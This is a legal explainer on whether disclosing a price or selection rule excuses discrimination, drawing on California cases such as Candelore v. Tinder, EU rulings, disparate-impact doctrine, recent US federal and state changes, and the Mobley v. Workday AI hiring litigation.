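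Four men later sued a supper club that had charged them more than women. On one night in June 2002, men paid $20 and women paid $15. Two days later, women got in free. The lower courts ruled that the men should have asked for the women's price, which none of them had done. In *Angelucci v. Century Supper Club* (2007), the California Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that if customers had to ask first, a business could go on advertising unequal prices as long as it gave equal treatment to people "knowledgeable and assertive enough to demand it". Other customers might discover only afterwards that they had paid more. It follows that a business cannot defend an unequal price by showing that its customers knew about it and didn't object.

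The club accused the men of visiting repeatedly to collect damages, which are at least $4,000 according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination at Business Establishments*. The court shared this concern to some degree but left it to the legislature. It agreed that nobody can sue over discrimination "in the abstract". A man who only saw the club's prices advertised would have no claim, but one who went in and paid $20 would.

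### Tinder's higher price from the age of 30

The dating app Tinder launched a premium service, Tinder Plus, in March 2015. Allan Candelore sued, alleging that it cost $19.99 a month for people aged about 30 and over, and $9.99 or $14.99 for younger people. A Tinder vice president had already told a news website that the company's testing showed younger users liked the service just as much but were "more budget constrained, and need a lower price to pull the trigger". Tinder argued that its prices were therefore not arbitrary. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the case before either side had presented evidence.

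In *Candelore v. Tinder, Inc.* (2018), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The court had to assume at this early stage that Candelore's allegations were true, so it decided only that they described a violation, not that Tinder had committed one. It was also willing to assume that Tinder was right about the average finances of the two age groups. But some people over 30 earn less than some people under 30, and the alleged rule could still make the older people pay twice as much. The court applied the principle from the pensions case *Manhart*. The state's Supreme Court had adopted that principle in 1982, when it ruled against a landlord who excluded all families with children because children tend to be noisy.

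Better market testing would not have answered this objection, because the results would still have been averages. The court refused Tinder's request to consider census data on income by age, reasoning that no group data could justify the price.

The court did not consider whether subscribers knew that older people paid more, or whether a warning beside the price would have helped Tinder. Tinder had publicly explained the price difference, but Candelore quoted the explanation in his complaint and the court found it inadequate. In January 2019, Tinder agreed to settle an age-discrimination lawsuit in federal court. Fortune's *California Tinder Users Swipe Left (and Go for Gold)* (2019) valued the proposed settlement at $23 million for about 230,000 Californian subscribers, or an average of $100 each.

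Another district of the same appeal court had reached the opposite conclusion about a luxury gym in San Francisco. In 2013, the gym charged people aged 18 to 29 about $140 a month, compared with about $195 for a standard membership. An expert for the gym calculated that San Franciscans under 30 had about half the median income of those aged 30 to 64. Daniel Javorsky, the member who sued, replied that age was a poor guide to income, because 28-year-olds had a median income at least as high as that of people aged 33, 35 and several other ages, including every age from 51 to 89.

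In *Javorsky v. Western Athletic Clubs, Inc.* (2015), the California Court of Appeal upheld the discount because people under 30, as a group, had less income than people over 30. The court added that the discount made healthy exercise more affordable and did not perpetuate harmful stereotypes. Some older members had complained when they learned about the discount, but the court gave their complaints no weight. Disclosure therefore did not matter to the outcome in this case or in Tinder's, which the company lost.

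Neither district can overrule the other. The judges in *Javorsky* feared that if a seller had to be right about every customer's finances, all age discounts would become illegal, since every age group contains richer and poorer people. The judges in *Candelore* answered that legislation supported the other age discounts that courts had upheld. They also observed that a discount for the young is in effect a surcharge on everyone else. Under Tinder's argument, a grocer could charge an unemployed 31-year-old twice as much as a 28-year-old with a job.

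Version A of the grocery subscription, which charges people more once they turn 60, would fail under the reasoning in *Candelore*. It would probably fail under *Javorsky* too, because the firm would have to show that people under 60 are worse off as a group than people over 60.

### Conditions that any customer can meet

The judges in Tinder's case did not object to charging people different prices to make more money. They suggested that Tinder could sell a basic and a more expensive version of its service, or offer a discount for paying several months in advance. People of any age who were short of money could then choose the cheaper option. In *Koire*, the judges also listed lawful discounts, including ones for customers who present a coupon, book ahead or have a particular bumper sticker.

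The distinction is between a personal trait, such as age or sex, and a condition that customers could meet regardless of their traits. Version C of the subscription appears lawful because it gives a lower price to customers who stop ordering for a month, which a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old can both do.

But this requires much less than a real opportunity to avoid the higher price. In *Candelore*, the court required only that any customer could "conceivably" meet the condition. Even a housebound customer who relies on deliveries could meet version C's condition in that sense.

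A seller can also choose a condition because one group is more likely to meet it. The judges in *Angelucci* described a Maryland delicatessen that gave discounts to customers wearing skirts. Men could qualify by wearing a skirt, but most recipients were women, and the delicatessen intended the offer to work like a ladies' night. In 1986, a Maryland appeals court upheld a finding that the discount was discriminatory.

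### Why many senior discounts are lawful

A cinema that advertises cheaper tickets for people over 65 uses an explicit age rule, but California courts have allowed discounts of this kind. The judges in *Koire* distinguished them from ladies' nights on the grounds that many older people have limited incomes, some cannot work because of poor health, and society accepts that people are entitled to retire. The law also severely restricts how much children can work. The state legislature had itself given older people cheaper public transport and state park passes. Women also earn less than men on average, but the state had tried to correct this through equal opportunities at work rather than discounts on services such as car washes.

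Later courts upheld cheaper cinema tickets for children and seniors, and a bank's higher interest rate for savers aged 55 and over. In the cinema case, the judges noted that everybody can benefit from such discounts, first as a child and then as an older person, which is not true of discounts based on race or sex.

This argument works better for some age rules than for others. A person who was 35 when Tinder Plus went on sale never had a chance to buy it at the price for younger users. A future senior discount also does little for someone who needs the lower price today.

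The judges in *Candelore* relied only on legislative support for senior discounts, and rejected letting sellers use age as a stand-in for income. A rich 70-year-old can still buy a cheaper cinema ticket than an unemployed 31-year-old, so the senior discount is no more accurate about individuals than Tinder's rule was. It is lawful because elected representatives, not just the seller, have decided that older people as a group should receive help. That may be a good reason to allow the discount, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a price should reflect each person's circumstances.

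### Europe's agreement with Tinder

European consumer authorities treated Tinder's prices mainly as a disclosure problem, and they had reason to, because Tinder had told customers very little. *A Consumer Investigation into Personalised Pricing* (2022), a study by Consumers International with the Mozilla Foundation, found that Tinder's terms of use mentioned prices varying by "region, length of subscription, bundle size and more". Its privacy policy mentioned discounts tailored to a user's profile. Neither document disclosed that age affected the price.

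Between May and September 2021, Consumers International asked volunteers in six countries to sign up and record the price of one month of Tinder Plus. There were 96 volunteers in each country, except South Korea, which had 48. The table shows the average prices, converted to US dollars.

| Country | Aged 18–29 | Aged 30–49 | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $11.17 | $17.73 | $17.32 |
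| United States | $11.91 | $16.96 | $15.94 |
| Netherlands | $9.98 | $20.08 | $19.41 |
| South Korea | $9.03 | $18.11 | $18.85 |
| India | $5.03 | $9.47 | $9.73 |
| Brazil | $3.44 | $3.52 | $3.49 |

Across the six countries, Tinder quoted people aged 30 to 49 an average of 65.3% more than people under 30. Age was clearly not the only factor, because Dutch volunteers saw 31 different prices, from $4.45 to $25.95, and some older people were quoted less than younger ones. The study found no statistically significant difference by gender or sexual preference, although its samples were too small to rule one out. The volunteers were not representative of their countries' populations. The prices are also five years old, so they are evidence only of how Tinder used to set prices.

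*Anmälan*, a complaint by the Swedish consumers' association Sveriges Konsumenter, reported that Tinder had 36 price levels in Sweden, from 30 to 369 kronor a month. The association could not work out which factors determined the price, so it could not prove that Tinder had discriminated. It asked Sweden's Equality Ombudsman to make the company explain, and asked the privacy and consumer authorities to investigate.

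The consumer authorities of Sweden and the Netherlands led a joint European investigation of Tinder from July 2022 to March 2024. *Tinder to inform consumers about price personalization*, by the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), reports that Tinder had been offering 50% off the first month to people who had shown less interest in the paid service, without telling them that an automated system had personalised the offer. Tinder promised to disclose this by mid-April 2024 and to identify the factors involved, such as a person's earlier interest. ACM considers that businesses must tell customers how they arrived at a personalised price, whereas the Consumer Rights Directive requires them only to say that the price was personalised.

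Tinder also committed not to charge different prices by age without informing consumers in advance, but this did not rule out age-based prices that it disclosed. According to EUbusiness, Tinder had already stopped offering undisclosed age-based prices in April 2022, before the investigation started.

On paper, Tinder could bring back a higher price for people over 30 in Europe without breaking its promise, as long as it announced the price difference. The same announcement would not help it in California if a court followed *Candelore*. The European authorities were enforcing consumer law, which protects customers from being misled. They did not decide that an openly age-based price would comply with discrimination law, so the two outcomes conflict less than they appear to. No EU directive bans age discrimination in the sale of goods and services, but some member states have national laws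 that do.

The promise to explain the 50% discount is probably more useful to customers than the promise about age, because they can hold out for a discount but cannot change their age.

### When the announcement itself breaks the law

Some discrimination laws cover statements as well as actions. The US Fair Housing Act prohibits making or publishing a statement about selling or renting a home that indicates a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, national origin or having children. A landlord who advertises "no children" breaks this rule even if no family applies.

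The ban also applies to some landlords whom the Act otherwise allows to discriminate. Under the Act, an owner who lives in a building with four or fewer flats may refuse to rent to a family with children, but she may not advertise that she will. In *United States v. Hunter* (1972), a federal appeals court applied the ban to a newspaper that had printed an advertisement for a flat in a "white home", even though the building was small enough to be exempt. The court reasoned that many such advertisements in one part of a city could deter Black people from looking for homes there, even where other landlords had to treat them equally. A separate civil rights law forbids racial discrimination even by small landlords.

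This ban can waste the time of the people it protects. Without an honest advertisement to warn her, a mother may spend an afternoon visiting a flat whose owner would never have rented it to her. Congress accepted this drawback to prevent the wider harm that open discrimination causes. If a landlord's AI screening software gave families with children lower scores, printing that rule in the listing would not excuse the scores and would probably be a further violation.

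Housing for older people is an exception. In the United States, a development for people aged 55 and over can lawfully exclude families with children, and advertise that it does, if at least 80% of its occupied homes have a resident aged 55 or over and it publishes and follows policies that show it intends to house this age group. Openness is therefore necessary for this age rule to be lawful, but it is not sufficient, because a development that published the same policies but let most of its homes to younger people would not qualify.

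Similar rules apply to job advertisements. Title VII prohibits employers from publishing notices that indicate a preference based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, unless religion, sex or national origin is a genuine qualification for the job. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act bans notices that indicate a preference based on age, and the federal regulations under it treat phrases such as "recent college graduate" as violations in most cases. They allow "retirees" and "over age 60" because the Act lets employers favour older workers.

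In *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Pittsburgh ordinance did not violate the First Amendment by prohibiting a newspaper from printing job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The majority reasoned that the hiring preferences were themselves illegal, so the city could ban advertisements for them, just as it could ban an advertisement for illegal drugs.

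The European Union's Court of Justice reached a similar result without a specific ban on advertisements. Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, needed more fitters, but one of its directors said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. Belgium's equality body took the company to court, although it could not identify anyone Feryn had rejected.

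In *Feryn* (2008), the Court held that an employer's public statement that it would not hire immigrants was direct discrimination under the Race Equality Directive, because it was likely to deter people of certain origins from applying. A company that announces such a policy may never have to reject anyone, whereas one that keeps it secret still receives applications from immigrants. If a victim had to come forward first, a statement would be harder to challenge the more applicants it deterred.

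The Court also held that a public statement of this kind is enough for a court to presume that the employer has a discriminatory recruitment policy. The employer must then prove otherwise, for instance by showing that it hires people of all origins. Penalties must be effective even without an identifiable victim, and could include an order to stop or to publicise the ruling. Under California's Unruh Act, by contrast, a customer must experience the unequal treatment before suing.

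### Published data and sex-based insurance premiums

EU law once came close to making disclosure a condition for explicit discrimination. A 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in the sale of goods and services required insurers to stop charging them different premiums under new contracts from 21 December 2007. But it let member states keep proportionate differences where sex was a determining factor in assessing risk. States that used this exception had to base it on accurate statistics and make sure the data were published and regularly updated.

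This was much more informative than a label beside a price. Anyone could examine the evidence, and the differences had to be proportionate to the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. The Belgian Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the exception was valid.

In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception to equal premiums, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it had no time limit. The Court did not find that the data were wrong or that member states had failed to publish them. It accepted that EU lawmakers, having chosen equal premiums as their goal, could have phased them in over a transitional period. But member states could have used this exception indefinitely, which would have defeated the directive's purpose. The Court therefore held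 that the exception was incompatible with the rights to non-discrimination and sex equality in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Council of the European Union had defended the exception by arguing that men and women might not be in comparable situations, since their risks differ statistically. The Court replied that the directive itself treated their situations as comparable. This reasoning is narrower than the principle in *Manhart*, because it depends on what lawmakers had already decided about insurance and sex. It does not imply that every premium based on group averages is unlawful, and EU insurers can still charge different premiums by age.

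Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court on the case, had proposed a broader ground. She argued insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as job, diet or driving habits, and that this was unacceptable however good the statistics were. The Court did not adopt her argument.

The European Commission explained in its guidelines on the ruling that insurers could still set premiums using a factor that correlates with sex, as long as it is a real risk factor in its own right. A car insurer can therefore charge more for a powerful engine, even if men are more likely to drive cars with one.

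## Does disclosure excuse a neutral rule that harms one group more?

A surcharge on powerful cars does not refer to a protected trait, and neither does version B of the grocery subscription, which costs $14 in postcodes without a supermarket and $10 elsewhere. Such a rule can still be impact-based discrimination if it burdens one group more and the business has no adequate reason for it. Announcing the rule does not give the business such a reason, and may even help people challenge it, because in the United States they have to show which practice caused the harm.

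### Duke Power's diploma rule

In the 1960s, workers at a Duke Power plant in North Carolina needed a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests to get any job above the lowest tier. These requirements applied to everyone. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and Black workers passed the tests much less often than white workers.

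Bains, the civil rights lawyer who wrote the Leadership Conference's report on AI and disparate impact, points out that the company adopted the diploma rule the year after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. It added the tests on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts still found that it had not intended to discriminate.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Duke Power's job requirements violated Title VII regardless of the company's intent. The company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance, and employees who had joined before it imposed them were still performing well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

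Duke Power did not hide its requirements. A labourer without a diploma knew what was keeping him out of the better jobs, but this knowledge did not make a diploma any more relevant to those jobs.

Later rulings and a 1991 amendment to Title VII turned *Griggs* into a procedure with three steps:

1. The worker identifies a particular employment practice and shows that it causes a disparity between groups. The comparison is with people who were qualified and available for the job, and the gap must be too large to put down to chance.
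2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would work equally well with less disparity.

The Supreme Court extended impact-based claims to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit argued that the way Texas distributed tax credits for low-income housing kept poorer Black families out of white suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the units that developers proposed in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas at least 90% white.

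The Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act by five votes to four, but set limits on them. Plaintiffs must show a robust causal link between a policy and the disparity, so that defendants are not held liable for inequalities they did not create. Defendants must also be allowed to explain the valid interests their policies serve.

### Version B in numbers

Suppose the grocery firm's customers belong to two ethnic groups, X and Y. If 60% of group X and 20% of group Y live in postcodes without a supermarket, group X pays $12.40 on average and group Y pays $10.80.

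A court would first ask whether this gap could be due to chance. With only ten customers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six, but with a hundred in each group, it would do so less than one time in a million. According to Bains, courts typically require that probability to be below 5%.

The firm would then have to justify the rule. It has a good case if drivers travel further to those postcodes and each subscription there costs $4 more to serve. But suppose only addresses more than ten miles from the warehouse cost more to serve, and 30% of group X and 15% of group Y live at those addresses. The firm could then surcharge only those addresses instead.

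| Who pays $14 | Share of group X | Share of group Y | Average price, X | Average price, Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcodes without a supermarket | 60% | 20% | $12.40 | $10.80 | $1.60 |
| Addresses over ten miles away | 30% | 15% | $11.20 | $10.60 | $0.60 |

If the distance rule recovers the cost of long deliveries equally well, it is a less discriminatory alternative. It leaves a 60-cent gap, which the firm could defend because it reflects a real cost. The firm might object that the postcode rule earns more, because it also charges $14 to some people near the warehouse. A court would then have to decide whether the firm's legitimate aim is to cover its costs or to charge as much as people without a supermarket will pay.

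This example borrows its steps from employment law, and a real grocery customer in the United States might be unable to bring such a claim in court. Bains lists federal statutes that cover impact-based discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and federally funded programmes, but acknowledges gaps in important sectors. California's Unruh Act, which men used to successfully challenge ladies' nights, would not help either. In a 1991 case about a landlord who accepted only tenants earning at least three times the rent, the state's Supreme Court held that the Act forbids only intentional discrimination. If the $14 were a mortgage fee instead of a delivery charge, group X would have a much better chance of having its claim heard in court.

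### The four-fifths guideline

Four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below that threshold. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves only a few people. A low ratio is a reason to ask the employer to justify the practice, but it does not settle whether the practice is unlawful.

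In version B, the firm offers the $10 price to 40% of group X and 80% of group Y, which gives a ratio of 0.5. That looks like a clear failure, but the ratio says little about a price, because it leaves out the amount of money:

- If the higher price were $10.10, the groups would pay $10.06 and $10.02 on average, and the ratio would still be 0.5.
- If the higher price were $50, they would pay $34 and $18, and the ratio would again be 0.5.
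- If 5% of group X and 1% of group Y paid the higher price, the ratio would be 95% to 99%, or 0.96. The rule would pass easily, although members of group X would be five times as likely to pay more.

Comparing selection rates makes sense for hiring, because an applicant either gets the job or doesn't. For prices, comparing what people pay after allowing for legitimate differences in cost is more informative. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, cite such a study by Bartlett and colleagues, who found that Latino and Black borrowers paid interest rates about 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points higher on home-purchase loans. On a $300,000 loan, that is $150 to $240 more in the first year.

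### What an announcement changes in court

None of the three steps depends on whether the business disclosed its rule. Even if the firm printed version B's rule beside every price, it would still have to justify the $14, and group X would still pay $1.60 more on average.

A disclosure could matter indirectly if it changed who pays. Suppose that half of the group X customers who pay $14 read the rule and arrange delivery to a workplace in a cheaper postcode. The share of the group paying $14 would fall from 60% to 30%, which would reduce the disparity that the firm has to defend. But this reduction would come from customers changing their behaviour, and the experiments in Dublin and Santiago give reason to doubt that many would notice the disclosure.

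Announcing a rule can also hide the disparity it causes. Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which would have ruled out about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The state argued in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* that the courts should look at its actual applicants instead of the whole population. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people who know they are too short may not apply. It struck down the rule, although it let the state reserve some guard jobs for men.

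Disclosing a neutral rule mostly helps the people challenging it, because they have to identify the specific policy that causes the harm. In *Inclusive Communities*, the non-profit won the argument about the law but lost its case in 2016, when the trial judge found that it had blamed the state's discretion in general without isolating a specific policy. Female employees of Walmart met a similar obstacle in 2011, when they wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million women. The Supreme Court held that leaving pay and promotion to thousands of local managers was not a common practice that they could challenge together.

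Kim and Eisler think algorithms remove this obstacle. A manager may judge two identical CVs differently on different days, but an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an expert can rerun it with altered inputs. Kim and Eisler conclude that existing law suits algorithms better than it suits people, and that victims rarely win because they "cannot challenge what they cannot see".

If Kim and Eisler are right, the kind of disclosure matters a great deal. A plaintiff can use disclosure of the rule to identify the practice she is challenging, and disclosure of its effects to show the disparity. A label like New York's gives her only a reason to start asking about them. Even disclosing the full rule may not be enough when a model combines hundreds of factors and nobody can tell which of them caused the disparity. Title VII partly deals with this by letting a worker challenge a whole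 decision process as one practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated.

### Electricity meters in a Bulgarian town

European law gives group X a clearer way to challenge the firm's postcode rule, because the Race Equality Directive covers goods and services. The firm would have to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

In *CHEZ* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice explained how demanding this is. A Bulgarian electricity company normally put its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mostly Roma district, it put them six or seven metres up because it believed people there often tampered with them. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter.

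The Court thought the practice might well be direct discrimination if ethnic stereotypes lay behind it. If it was neutral, the company had to prove that tampering was a real problem there and that no less restrictive method would work. Even then, a Bulgarian court would have to weigh the company's aims against the residents' interest in checking their consumption and receiving electricity in a way that was not offensive or stigmatising.

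Part of the harm was that anyone on the street could see the meters, which made the whole district look full of thieves. A grocery firm that announced a surcharge for certain postcodes could cause some of the same offence.

The EU test is stricter than Title VII in how it weighs interests. Under Title VII, an employer with a proven business necessity wins unless the worker can identify an equally good alternative. Under *CHEZ*, a business can lose even when no alternative exists, if its rule harms people out of proportion to what it achieves. *CHEZ* also requires the business to show that no milder rule would work, instead of requiring the worker to find one.

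### The firefighters' exam in New Haven

If a business discovers a disparity and corrects it by treating the groups differently, the correction can itself be illegal discrimination, as *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. New Haven, Connecticut, used written and oral exams to choose which firefighters to promote. On the exam for lieutenants, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough for the existing vacancies. After public hearings, the city threw out the results because it feared that minority firefighters would sue.

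White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued instead, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who passed, which was disparate treatment. To justify that, it needed "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The pass rates were far below the four-fifths guideline, but the city would have lost such a case only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally good alternative, and the Court saw no strong evidence of either. The city's openness about its reasons made it easier to prove that race had motivated the decision.

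The grocery firm could make the same mistake. If it kept the postcode rule and took $1.60 off the price for everyone in group X, both groups would pay $10.80 on average. But in a postcode without a supermarket, a customer in group X would pay $12.40 and a neighbour in the other group would pay $14, because of their ethnic origin. The firm would have replaced an arguable case of impact-based discrimination with an obvious case of explicit discrimination. Since 1991, Title VII has also specifically barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different pass marks, by race or sex.

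The distance rule is safer because it treats neighbours alike whatever their origin. The majority in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider race while designing a test, to give everyone a fair opportunity. On that reasoning, a developer could compare several hiring models before launch and choose an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. Changing the results after applicants have their scores is much riskier.

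### Should the law reach beyond intent?

The federal government now takes a stricter view of such corrections. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, states that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The opinion also makes the best case for narrowing disparate-impact liability.

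The argument starts from the fact that almost every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others. An employer that can be sued over any disparity may find it cheapest to hire by quota. The government would then be pushing private employers into racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself to practise. The Supreme Court expressed a similar worry about quotas in *Inclusive Communities*. The employer could instead prove that its test predicts performance, but the 1978 guidelines list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation for such a study, depending on its type. A small company could struggle to produce them, even for a sensible test.

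The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore make all three steps harder for workers. An employer would need to show only that its practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to support their claim of causation from the start of a case and prove that their alternative was just as effective, including in cost. Liability would serve to "smoke out" hidden intent, so an employer would lose only when the evidence strongly suggested it had intended to discriminate.

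The worry about quotas has some force, but the law already discourages them, since an employer that hires by quota risks losing a case like *Ricci*. The narrower test is also difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lists high school graduation requirements among practices that courts should presume to be job-related, but the Court struck down such a requirement in *Griggs*. Duke Power's stated purpose, improving the general quality of its workforce, was rational. The Office replies that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination. They did, but the Court accepted that the company had no discriminatory intent and ruled against it anyway. Congress later wrote "business necessity" into the statute and required employers to prove it.

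Bains argues for keeping the liability because few people design AI systems to discriminate, so a test of intent would miss most of the harm. The law does not require equal outcomes, since an employer can keep a practice if it has a good reason for it. The liability also gives developers a motive to look for barriers that exclude qualified people, and employers benefit from finding those people.

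Machine learning makes the choice between these tests more important. A model uses factors because they help predict something in its training data, so almost any model could pass a test of being "helpful". Suppose a company's managers have rarely promoted women, and it trains a model to predict whom they would promote. The model may predict the managers' choices very accurately and still be a poor guide to who would do the job well. The company would discover this if it had to prove a connection with job performance, but may never check if it only has to avoid intentional discrimination.

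### Federal enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to end disparate-impact liability wherever the administration could, according to Bains. The Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using disparate impact in their civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

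Financial regulators followed. The agency that supervises national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to rewrite its credit regulation so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate-impact claims. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to delete its regulation on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts.

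In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its impact-based rules under Title VI, the law on federally funded programmes. This may be the repeal that matters most to the people affected, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules, which leaves enforcement to the agencies alone.

The EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. The agency also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, although other agencies could continue to use the guidelines.

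The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to stop requiring employers to file reports on the demographic make-up of their workforces. These reports disclose effects to the government instead of the public. Without them, the agency would have more trouble noticing when a company employs few people from one group, whatever theory of discrimination the agency wanted to pursue.

The statutes remain in force. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and tenants can still rely on *Inclusive Communities*. The opinion expressly does not address age claims, which are easier to defend against because an employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age. Credit claims are less certain because the Supreme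 Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims.

Kim and Eisler add that a later administration can overrule the opinion. An employer that stops testing its hiring system now might therefore satisfy the current administration and still lose in court to a rejected applicant or a future administration.

### How states have responded

Some states have strengthened the same kind of liability. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. The law also forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected traits and requires them to tell workers that they use AI. An employer that gives this notice must still follow the other two rules.

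Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated system made the decision. The state's civil rights commission may consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, but testing does not guarantee immunity. From October 2027, employers will also have to disclose the system's purpose, the categories of data it uses and how it assesses people, but the law does not treat these disclosures as a defence.

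In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted rules that apply impact-based liability to shops and other public accommodations, as well as to jobs, housing and credit. A customer in group X might therefore have a claim there over version B. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026.

The federal government may challenge some of these measures. Bains describes a December 2025 executive order that directs agencies to argue that existing federal law overrides state AI laws, and considers the order's legal theories far-fetched.

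### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit over Workday's hiring software is an important American test of impact-based liability for AI. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's products, some of which compare applicants with job postings. Mobley says that employers using Workday's AI tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday instead of the employers, and in July 2024 the federal court in northern California let his impact-based claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

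In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 people have joined. She described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", which the women who sued Walmart could not show in their case.

Workday then argued that only employees, not applicants, can bring impact-based age claims. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have taken that view, according to HR Dive, but Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026. She also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not show how the software could have detected those conditions, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

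On 22 June, Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a revised disability claim, which alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She dismissed a new claim by an Asian American applicant because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

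In the latest ruling, in early July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages anyone.

Workday's next arguments address the first of the three steps. On 10 November 2026, it asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000 and to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says that the case concerns three features, that two companies built them using different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. If Lin agrees, the "unified policy" could count as thousands of separate practices.

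Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It notes that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most people who apply for a job don't get it, so rejections at both kinds of employer do not show that older applicants fared equally well at both.

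Workday's strongest argument is that there is "no evidence" its features scored most of the 15,000 people. An applicant can hardly rebut this herself, because a rejection email looks the same whether software or a recruiter ranked her. If employers had told each applicant when a feature scored her, she could show that she belongs in the case, but she would still need to know how the feature treated older applicants as a group. Workday has tested its software for bias, but Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, so the plaintiffs cannot see them. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

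## Can a disclosure show whom an AI system disadvantages?

Even if every Workday applicant learned their own score, none could tell from it whether the software rated older people lower. Finding a pattern by age requires figures for many applicants.

Outsiders can sometimes work out whom a simple written rule disadvantages. If a firm announces that it charges more in certain postcodes, a journalist can look up who lives there. Outsiders can rarely do this with a rule that a model has learned from data.

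### Why a learned rule is hard to announce

Version B of the grocery subscription can be described in one sentence because it uses a single factor. Suppose the firm instead trains a model on 300 facts about each customer to predict who will accept a price of $14. Customers who buy nappies might then pay more, but only if they order on weekday evenings and rarely use coupons. With 300 inputs, there are 44,850 pairs that could interact, before counting combinations of three or more. The firm could publish the list of inputs, but customers would not learn from it which ones raise the price. Many inputs would raise the price for some customers and lower it for others, depending on the other inputs.

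Publishing the code would not solve the problem. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that it is mathematically impossible to determine what an algorithm will do just by reading its code, so someone has to run it. The firm may also retrain the model every month on new sales, so a description that was accurate in March could be wrong in April, even if nobody at the firm decided to change anything.

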